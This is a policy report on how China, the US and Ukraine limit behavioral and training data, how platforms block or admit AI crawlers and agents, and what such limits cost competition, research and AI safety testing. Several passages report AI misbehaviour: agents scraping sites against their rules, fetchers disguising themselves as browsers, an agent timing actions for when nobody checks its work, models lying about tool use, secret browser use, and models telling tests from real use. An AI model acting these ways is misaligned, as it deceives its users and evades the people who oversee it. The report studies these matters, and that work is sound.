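Data localization and export limits do not stop a Chinese developer from training on Chinese data. Alibaba runs some of the country's largest online shops and also develops Qwen, an open-weight model. China's privacy law sets conditions for training on customers' purchases, but the localization rules add no further conditions. If Alibaba did train Qwen on those purchases, the records would stay in China, but people anywhere could download the resulting weights.

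China can block the export of some algorithms, but it does so through a list of restricted technologies that is separate from its data rules. In 2020 it expanded the list to include systems that recommend content based on people's data, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The eventual deal shows that localization does little to stop a domestic company from training on the data it holds. Since January 2026, a mostly American-owned joint venture has run TikTok in the United States. It keeps American users' data in Oracle's American cloud, and it announced that it would retrain the recommendation system on that data.

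### American limits on sales to adversaries

The United States restricts sales of personal data to certain countries, but it doesn't generally require companies to store that data domestically. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* describes the department's program as "effectively export controls" on data. The program took effect on April 8, 2025, and full enforcement began on July 8, after a 90-day grace period, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the six countries covered as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The program also covers companies and people tied to those countries.

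The rule applies to "bulk" data, and the threshold depends on the type:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as an advertising ID with an IP address | 100,000 people |

Financial records include card purchases. Clicks are not a separate category, but the identifiers attached to them can bring a large file under the rule. According to Cleary Trade Watch, the rule applies even if the data is anonymized or encrypted, which makes it stricter than California's Delete Act or the EU's proposed rule on pseudonymized data.

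An American company may not knowingly sell or license such data to a buyer from one of the six countries. It may take on suppliers, employees or investors from those countries if it follows government security requirements. A buyer in any other foreign country must promise not to resell the data to the six countries. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) illustrates this rule with an advertising exchange. Exemptions cover ordinary financial and telecom services, routine business within a corporate group, some medical research and official government work.

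Congress had already passed a narrower law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024. It applies only to data brokers and covers four countries, leaving out Cuba and Venezuela, but it applies to any volume of data. Orrick's *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations of foreign adversary data protection* (2026) lists health, financial, genetic, biometric and location data among the types it protects. The act also protects records of a person's activity across different websites, so it is better suited to restricting click data than the Justice Department's rule.

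The 2024 act's lack of a minimum matters because the Justice Department's thresholds apply separately to each pair of buyer and seller. If 110 brokers each sold the locations of 1,000 phones to the same Chinese company, it could collect location data on up to 110,000 phones without any broker crossing the threshold. The act forbids these sales, but only by brokers. A shop or app that sells data on its own customers isn't covered and could still sell batches below the threshold.

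Enforcement has been light so far. In February 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to 13 brokers that were offering to reveal which Americans serve in the armed forces (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia*, 2026). Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department seems to have announced a penalty under these rules. Private lawyers are also testing lawsuits based on the rules (Venable, *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes*, 2026).

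### When a model leaves and the data doesn't

The Justice Department considered AI models when it wrote the rule. In one example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk personal data. The subsidiary may not license the chatbot to its parent if it knows, or should know, that the right prompts would make the chatbot reveal the data. Licensing the chatbot would not necessarily be a violation if the data could not be extracted from it.

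Another of the rule's examples comes even closer to manipulation. An online gambling company's algorithm analyzes personal identifiers to find impulsive users and target them with advertisements. A subsidiary of a Chinese company licenses the algorithm so that its parent can recover the identifiers from the training data. The rule treats this as evasion, again because the parent gets the identifiers. If nobody could recover them, the parent could presumably buy a tool for spotting impulsive gamblers. European regulators leave the same gap when they allow a developer to keep using a model that it trained unlawfully and then anonymized.

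The rule also misses training data that describes no real person. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, complains that some of the specialized training data built by American companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor reaches Chinese labs while policymakers worry about chips. He thinks existing law could stop these sales. Stopping them would restrict what Chinese models learn much more directly than the rule on personal data does, but it would have little to do with behavioral data.

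### Ukraine's training in place

The Ukrainian government set the terms for training on its combat footage in Resolution No. 310 in March 2026. The defense ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, offers 5 million labeled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. The ministry keeps adding more, according to its *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

The Ukrainian law firm Asters explains the procedure in Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*:

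1. A company applies and shows that it has no ties to Russia and is not under sanctions.
2. The ministry reviews the application within 30 days.
3. The two sides sign an agreement that sets where and for how long the company may use the platform, how the ministry will monitor it, and what happens if it breaks the terms.
4. The company trains and tests its model on the platform. It may not copy, extract or pass on the footage.

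Foreign defense ministries can join through agreements between governments. Britain became the first foreign partner on August 24, 2026, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes partners as having "direct access" to two million hours of video, but the resolution expressly rules out access that would allow copying.

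She also reports that the collection grows by more than five terabytes a day, about a thousand times the volume of a location feed on a million people. Its size probably helps Ukraine, because copying it over a network would be easier to notice than copying the location feed.

Unlike the Chinese and American data rules, Ukraine's resolution also covers finished AI models. It counts those developed in the project as military goods, and exporting them requires a permit. Once a model has been exported, Ukraine can withhold only new footage. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, doubt that Ukraine could credibly threaten to cut partners off completely, since it depends on them for weapons. If it restricts access too much, partners may invest in alternatives. The United States and Israel have their own combat data, although most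 of it comes from overhead surveillance and fights against weaker opponents.

A bank could host a developer's model, train it on behavioral data such as customers' payments, and let only the weights leave. This would protect the records better than selling them, provided the bank first checked whether the model could reproduce any. But if the model had learned when people short of money accept expensive loans, that knowledge would leave with the weights. To prevent this, the bank would have to keep the weights and let the developer use the model only on the bank's computers.

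### Who loses access

The three arrangements affect developers quite differently:

| | China's rules | American rules | Ukraine's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer without local users | Needs someone in China to send the data lawfully, or must train there | Can't buy bulk data if tied to the six countries; others must promise not to resell to them | Can train if approved, but gets no copy |
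| Domestic developer | Can train, subject to privacy law | Unaffected | Can train if approved, but gets no copy |
| Foreign company with local users | Above the thresholds, needs approval to send their data home | Can collect data directly from its users | Not applicable |

The last row shows the biggest gap in the American rules. Both rules restrict companies that pass data on, so they don't stop a Chinese chatbot from collecting whatever Americans type into it. The woman's bank can't sell her payment records and those of 10,000 other customers to a Chinese developer, but she can tell the developer's chatbot about the television and the quarrel with her husband. Congress had to pass a separate law to force the sale of TikTok.

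Ukraine's platform does best on refusal and gatekeepers because one ministry controls the footage. Thousands of companies hold American behavioral data, so some of it will get out despite a transfer limit. Quietly sending a file to a server abroad is also harder to detect than a sale, because the transfer looks like other internet traffic.

These controls are imprecise if the aim is to limit manipulation. The Chinese and American rules classify data by type, volume and destination, largely without regard to what a model will do with it. Even Ukraine's custody of its footage doesn't limit the results to battlefield use. For example, one of the British pilots uses Ukrainian data to turn buried cables into sensors that protect a military site from spies and "protestors".

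### Denying a rival the means to target people

Defenders of transfer limits can reply that the limits have another purpose, which is to keep a hostile state from finding and pressuring particular people. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) makes a good case that this danger is real. Journalists got 3.6 billion location records from a broker and used them to trace the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials, including where they lived and worked. In a separate investigation, WIRED found up to 189 phones inside Büchel, a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. That is below the rule's threshold of 1,000 phones, but the rule sets no minimum for locations on its list of sensitive government sites.

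AI makes such records more useful. In 2020 the US National Intelligence Council expected that China would combine foreign citizens' data with AI to automatically identify people to target with propaganda or censorship. A person can follow a few officers by hand, but a model could search all of the journalists' records and suggest which officers have debts or visit a casino.

For this purpose, a transfer limit withholds information that neither synthetic data nor last year's records can replace, such as where an officer slept last night. Cutting off a live feed could therefore reduce a rival's abilities within days, much faster than cutting off text would make a model worse at arguing.

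Despite the limit, a rival can still get data by using front companies, collecting it through its own apps, or stealing it. In 2020 the United States charged four Chinese military officers with hacking the credit bureau Equifax, which lost data on nearly 150 million Americans in the breach. Keeping data inside a country doesn't keep it safe either. The Department of Justice cites researchers who found black-market services that pay insiders at Chinese companies to look up people's bank accounts, hotel bookings and locations for customers.

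Even a partial barrier to exporting live data is worth having, because stealing a live feed is harder and riskier than subscribing to one. It mostly protects soldiers, officials and dissidents whom a foreign government wants to find. It would do much less to stop that government from persuading the American public, since personal data seems to make political arguments only slightly more persuasive. It also wouldn't stop an American company from using location records to decide when to offer an indebted officer a loan.

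## Can platforms refuse AI systems access to what their users do?

Platforms can keep most outside AI systems away from private records such as purchases and messages, but they have less control over public posts and over agents that users let into their own accounts. Suppose the woman who bought a television also complained about its price on Reddit. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, can read her post. The shop shows her order history only to someone logged in as her, so the crawler can't read it, but an agent with her password can.

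### Asking crawlers to stay away

The weakest barrier is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it wants to keep out and the pages they should avoid. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it. In late November 2026, 16.8% of popular sites with a readable file asked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay out, according to AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026). Only 6.7% asked the same of OpenAI's search crawler, presumably because sites want to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

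Whether crawlers obey depends a good deal on who runs them. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the file on a busy Duke University website every two weeks. The strictest version told most programs to stay off every page. The researchers then measured what share of each program's requests went to robots.txt itself, the one file it could still read:

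| Program | Company | Requests that obeyed a total ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% |

The average was 77% for programs that collect AI training data, 35% for AI search crawlers, and 1% for browsers that run without a screen, which scrapers often use. Some of the noncompliance may come from programs using a false name, since any program can identify itself as Applebot.

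Programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question matter more for live data than training crawlers do, because they can read the page's current version. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that such visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. These programs also seem less likely than training crawlers to obey robots.txt. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues put test pages online between September and November 2026 and asked AI services about them. Anthropic's fetcher had checked robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, never requested the file, although it had obeyed the ban at Duke. The researchers saw no sign that xAI's fetcher requested it either.

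OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply when a person starts the request. The test sites let every program in, so the experiment shows which fetchers check for a ban but not whether they obey it. But Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that ChatGPT's fetcher reaches sites that disallow it.

AI agents will usually copy a web page when told to, even if the site forbids it. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping. Five of the agents almost never refused, and the sixth, Grok, refused 11% of the time. When they pasted a site's rules into the instructions, GPT, Claude and Gemini refused more than 70% of the time. Human participants disobeyed the rules about as often as the agents did.

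A developer could presumably get some of this improvement by automatically showing an agent the rules of each site it visits. Checking robots.txt alone wouldn't be enough, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping only in their terms of service.

### Technical blocks and login walls

A site can also refuse to send the page, but it first has to recognize the visitor, usually by the name the program gives, its network address or its behavior. xAI's fetcher is hard to recognize. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it gave the name of an ordinary browser, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. The researchers checked 100 of these requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centers would have missed the other 62.

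According to research reviewed in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, sites can detect agents that browse like a person because the agents still behave differently from people, but puzzles and similar challenges don't reliably stop them. Many sites also do little to block bots. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a DataDome test in which 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten test bots. DataDome sells bot protection, so it has a reason to make websites look exposed.

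Login walls protect private records much better, because the platform can see what each account requests and can close the account. They don't stop an agent that has the user's password. DataDome found that AI systems' requests to login pages had risen eightfold in six months.

Even a successful block on public pages takes time to take full effect, because AI services keep copies of the pages they fetch. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. After a page changed, their answers could be out of date for half an hour to more than a day.

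### Charging for access

Many platforms offer an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. The platform can charge for it, limit what it returns, or withdraw it. Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in 2023 and licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI the following year. Its restrictions therefore do less to keep the posts from frontier models than to determine which AI companies pay for them. Researchers who had used the API for free also lost access.

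In 2025, Slack, a workplace chat service, changed its API terms to stop other companies from copying customers' messages in bulk or training language models on them. Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells AI products that work with the same messages.

Platforms also find it hard to tie payment to use. Chen and colleagues point out that a platform charging an AI service for each page it fetches can't tell how many people's questions the service then answers from its copy.

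### Reddit's lawsuits

Terms of service matter more if a platform can enforce them in court. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. It also alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. Anthropic disputes the claims and tried to move the case to federal court. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to keep Reddit's five claims in federal court and found that the user agreement bound Anthropic, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Anthropic broke the agreement.

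The finding could help other platforms. Users generally own the copyright in what they post, so a platform often can't sue for copyright infringement. A contract claim doesn't require the platform to own the copyright.

Contracts are less useful when an AI company gets the data through a third party. Reddit has also sued the AI search company Perplexity and SerpApi, which copies and sells search results. Reddit alleges that SerpApi took Reddit posts from Google's results and supplied them to Perplexity. On July 31, 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. A final judgment is probably some way off.

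Reddit relies on an American law against bypassing the technical protection of copyrighted works. Google used the same law against SerpApi, but a judge dismissed the case in July and allowed Google to file again. The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) objects that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts and that SerpApi copied them from Google's site, not Reddit's. If courts agree with him, any platform that wants to appear in search results will have trouble controlling who copies its posts from those results.

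### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop for the user. Amazon sued to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. Amazon and Perplexity disagreed largely about Perplexity's decision not to disclose that an AI agent was visiting, which made its visits look like those of an ordinary browser.

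On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Federal hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without permission, and the court held that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

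The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, but enforcing them might mean closing its own customers' accounts.

The screenshots are a live stream of behavioral data. If the woman asks the assistant to find the receipt for her television, a picture of her past orders may go to Perplexity. Under this ruling, Amazon probably can't use hacking law to prevent that.

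The ruling may not cover every agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided only on the facts before it, and Comet runs on the user's own computer. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, which kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. OpenAI's Dots can keep working after the user closes the app, so they presumably run on OpenAI's servers, which makes them look more like Power Ventures than like Comet.

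### When a platform has to let rivals in

Competition authorities may forbid a platform from refusing access. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to bar other companies from offering general AI assistants there, while keeping its own assistant, Meta AI. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change that December, and Meta later offered to readmit rivals for a fee.

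The European Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to survive. On June 9, 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. In its full decision, released in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

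Under the order, rival chatbots receive what people write to them on WhatsApp but can't read people's messages to each other.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including those of Amazon, Google and Meta, to give users and any company they authorize free, continuous, real-time access to the data those users generate on the platforms' main services. If a user authorizes the developer of an AI agent to receive her order history, Amazon may have to supply it. A government in the EU therefore couldn't ask these platforms to refuse all agents without changing that law.

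### Agents that users invite in

OpenAI introduced Dots in September 2026 for subscribers who paid at least $100 a month and extended them to its $20 plan on December 2. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced how many people use them. Meta's Muse is free. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

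Even a small task can require an agent to read a lot. The journalist Casey Newton had a Dot, an OpenAI agent, help him with a form for an insurance broker. The agent found his lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). It also turned down a radio interview because it could see that his calendar was full then.

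OpenAI's Dots agents can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and users in the United States can let the agents make purchases, provided the user approves each one (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*; Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). This approval protects users' money more than their data, because by the time an agent asks whether to buy something, it has already read the data that led it to suggest the purchase.

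Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions, which gives the company a reason to want an agent that persuades people to buy. Muse already records which prompts work on each user.

### How a connector passes data

Many agents read accounts through connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 and that OpenAI and Google later adopted. A connector translates between the agent's app and a service such as email. If the email company runs the connector itself, the process goes roughly like this:

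1. The woman asks to connect her email. The company shows her what the agent would be able to do, such as read messages or send them.
2. If she agrees, the company gives the agent's app a token, a digital key that works only for those actions.
3. The connector sends the app a list of tools, such as "search messages", with a description of each.
4. When the model needs a tool, it writes a request, and the app sends this to the connector with the token.
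5. The connector returns the matching messages, and the app adds them to the text the model is reading.

The email company can narrow access when it asks for the woman's permission. Google, for example, lets apps request only the senders, subject lines and other headers of someone's emails, or only the busy times on their calendar. A connector could also offer a tool that finds receipts from one shop instead of a tool that searches every message.

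Narrowing a permission often removes less information than one might hope. If the software agent in the earlier example could see only the busy times in its reviewer's calendar, it wouldn't see why she was unavailable, but it could still identify when nobody was likely to check its work.

The connector can also log each request, so an inspector could find out that an agent arranging a refund had searched the woman's messages to her husband. But a detailed log is another record of her behavior that somebody has to protect.

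To revoke access, the company cancels the app's token. The app's next request then fails, although some services let existing tokens expire first, which often takes about an hour. Revoking access does not delete data the app has already copied.

None of these limits is automatic. The MCP specification says developers should get users' consent before sharing their data, but acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this. An agent that signs in with a user's password faces even fewer limits, because it can usually see everything the user sees. A platform that refuses to offer a connector may therefore push agents toward signing in this way, which exposes the most data.

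### What a single gatekeeper can achieve

Of the five tests for controls, platforms do best on the number of gatekeepers. A platform is usually the only source of its own live stream, and it can close an API or cancel a token without getting many data brokers to cooperate. But an agent shut out of Amazon could still find records of purchases in the user's email or bank account.

Platforms can readily detect a program that uses an API or a connector, since each request carries a key that identifies it, but they have trouble detecting one that looks like an ordinary browser. A platform's ability to refuse access then depends on where the platform is. American hacking law offers little help against an agent on the user's own computer, at least in the western states, and European law may require the platform to cooperate.

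Cutting off a live data stream can hinder an AI agent immediately. For example, an agent that can't see a user's bank balance this week can't time a loan offer around it. However, cutting off the stream doesn't change what a model has already learned.

Platforms do worst on precision, because they choose whom to exclude for commercial reasons. On new websites, one large network blocks agents by default from pages that show advertisements, presumably because agents don't look at the advertisements. Amazon's lawsuit would keep out an agent that looks for refunds as well as one that talks people into buying things they don't need. A platform also knows little about what a developer does with the platform's data, and earns nothing by finding out.

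Platforms also seldom exclude their own AI. Amazon launched its own shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024, two years before it won its order against Perplexity's. If a government let platforms decide which AI systems get access, Google could block rival agents from Gmail while its own model, Gemini, kept reading the messages.

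## What harm do limits on behavioral data cause?

Limits on behavioral data can strengthen the largest technology companies, keep outside researchers from noticing manipulation, and make AI models harder to test. A rule against sharing data mainly hurts small companies and researchers, while a rule against keeping it mainly hurts safety work. Rules that require data to be stored locally can make it easier for governments to get their own people's records. Most of the evidence on costs comes from the GDPR, and the most alarming figures are probably too high.

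### Competition

If a rule makes it harder to share data, a startup loses a source of data that Google doesn't need, because Google has billions of users of its own. People add to this advantage when they let a company collect their data but not share it. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the economic research by Martin and von Grafenstein, cites a well-known company that asked its customers to renew their consent. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 4.7% let the company track their location and 3.5% let it share their data with others.

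The best measurement of how such limits affect a market covers the software that websites get from outside vendors, for example to sell advertisements or count visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors for European visitors fell by 15%. Small vendors lost the most, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The rise didn't depend on whether a website asked visitors for consent, so the websites' own caution probably caused it.

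By the end of 2018, the websites were using as many vendors as before. Regulators hadn't fined any of the vendors that year, and Johnson and colleagues think companies may have become less afraid of the law. A strictly enforced limit might therefore protect privacy more and also harm competition more.

Limits on behavioral data may not make every market more concentrated. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR made the European social media market less concentrated up to 2020, after which the effect faded.

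The estimated harm is much larger for phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, halved the number of new ones, and reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at the time. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the GDPR applied there too. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% from the end of 2017 to the end of 2018, and Europe provided less than 18% of the store's revenue. The GDPR may still have made some apps unprofitable, but it probably explains only a small part of the missing third.

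Another widely cited result has a similar weakness. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a cloud computing company. After the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American ones. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the drop was largest among manufacturers, even though they use less personal data than software companies, and suspect that the American boom in AI investment explains much of the gap. Even if the GDPR caused the whole gap, it raised companies' production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, according to Demirer and colleagues' estimate.

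Other estimates lie between these extremes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding by Frey and Presidente that the GDPR cut technology companies' profits by about 2.1% and burdened small companies more. Martin and von Grafenstein also review studies that found venture capital deals in the EU fell 22% to 25% relative to the American trend. Young companies that relied on data lost the most investment, which is worrying if later research confirms it.

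The closest evidence for AI comes from California. After the state's privacy law restricted trade in data, voice-assistant companies that already had plenty of their own data invested more and satisfied their customers better than their competitors did. Strict controls on data brokers might likewise help OpenAI and Google at the expense of smaller developers.

One remedy is to limit what companies do with their own users' data as well. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, proposed this to Congress in 2023. Kak's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* called for binding rules on how much user data a company may collect and on reusing that data to train AI. These rules would remove some of the large companies' advantage, but their models would keep what they had already learned, while a startup would have to follow the rules from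 its first day.

*Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* (Riley, 2025) proposes the opposite remedy, which is to let people transfer their chat histories directly from one AI service to another. This would help competition, because a new chatbot could start with the same information about a user as her old one. But it would also give a second company a record of her private conversations, which is the kind of transfer that a data-flow control is meant to prevent.

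### Research and oversight

Detecting a manipulation campaign usually requires comparing many accounts and seeing how people respond to them. Platforms can do this with their own records, but outside researchers depend on platforms for access, and platforms have been withdrawing it.

X, formerly Twitter, ended free use of its API in 2023 and offered large customers packages starting at $42,000 a month. That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about the change. The researchers reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists had used it to trace false stories during elections, but most journalists can't use its replacement, which is open to academics and nonprofit researchers.

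Privacy law didn't require companies to make these decisions, but the decisions still show what a strict limit on sharing could do if it made no exception for research. The survey measures lost projects, not unnoticed campaigns, which nobody can count.

The EU has tried to restore access through its Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms and search engines give data to researchers who study risks to society. Researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts anyone can read, but since October 2025 they have had to apply to a national regulator for private data. The regulator checks their independence, security and reasons for needing the data.

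Access to public data has improved somewhat. TikTok reported accepting 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. But in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave it six months to carry the plan out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The American government has since joined X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

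Regulators had received 49 applications for access to private data under the EU's Digital Services Act by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September, almost a year into the process, they had approved none, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk.

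One team's experience helps explain the delay. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe asking for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 election. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven points. The team hadn't even proved that its members were university researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. They now advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

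These rules could also be used to study chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties normally begin four months after designation, so researchers may soon be able to request data on how ChatGPT influences its users. But OpenAI could argue that the designation covers only conversations in which ChatGPT searches the web. Researchers have also asked platforms for the results of internal A/B tests, which would show what a company has learned about changing people's behavior.

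Clean rooms are secure systems that can protect users' privacy by letting researchers analyze data but not freely copy it. Democracy Reporting International (2025) supports clean rooms for private data but considers them too restrictive for public posts, which researchers should be able to store themselves. Researchers also need to bring in other data and let reviewers repeat the analysis. EDMO (2024), a European network of disinformation researchers, found that having an independent body handle the vetting could make the process much faster.

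A study of the 2020 American election shows that restricted access can work. Meta ran experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users with a group of outside academics, who chose the questions but didn't handle the raw data. One experiment replaced thousands of users' personalized feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but after three months their political polarization hadn't detectably changed. The study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, praised the research but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta could decide whether to take part. A legal right of access is meant to solve that problem, once regulators begin approving requests.

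### Safety testing and misuse

Developers use real conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. It takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
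3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model checks the replies for misbehavior, such as lying about having used a tool.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the prediction was.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the frequency of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the behaviors that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

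Tests that simulate deployment using real conversations are also hard for models to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A rule that kept developers from using real conversations would take away one of the few kinds of test with this advantage.

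The method has serious gaps. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would secretly use its web browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. It also can't be expected to catch behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which might include the most dangerous kinds.

Older public conversations could replace some of the private ones. The researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a set of conversations that people agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. If a model misbehaved 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical estimate might be 6 or 18 from recent data and 4 or 24 from WildChat. WildChat would become less useful as people found new uses for chatbots, but a developer could pay volunteers for new conversations.

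Staff can supply data too. OpenAI tested coding agents on about 120,000 of its employees' sessions, and the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code. Staff data suits tests of coding agents because the staff do the same sort of work as many customers, but it would be a poor way to learn how a chatbot treats someone who is lonely or in debt.

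Detecting misuse depends more heavily on customers' data. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a model to summarize each conversation without private details and then groups similar summaries. Another model describes each group, and the system discards groups too small to protect the people in them. Staff see the descriptions rather than the conversations. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which was hard to notice from any single conversation.

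Clio restricts what staff can see, but the company's computers still have to process everyone's conversations. If a law made developers delete each conversation as soon as it ended, Clio would have no past conversations to compare, and a propaganda campaign spread over a thousand accounts would be much harder to find.

An exemption for safety work could preserve most of these benefits, and for testing it could cover only a small share of messages. A developer needs a random sample of about 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI said in 2025 that people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day, so that sample is about one in 4,000 of a single day's messages. To detect misuse, developers need to cover nearly all conversations, because a small sample would probably miss most of a campaign's accounts, but they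 might need the conversations for only a few weeks.

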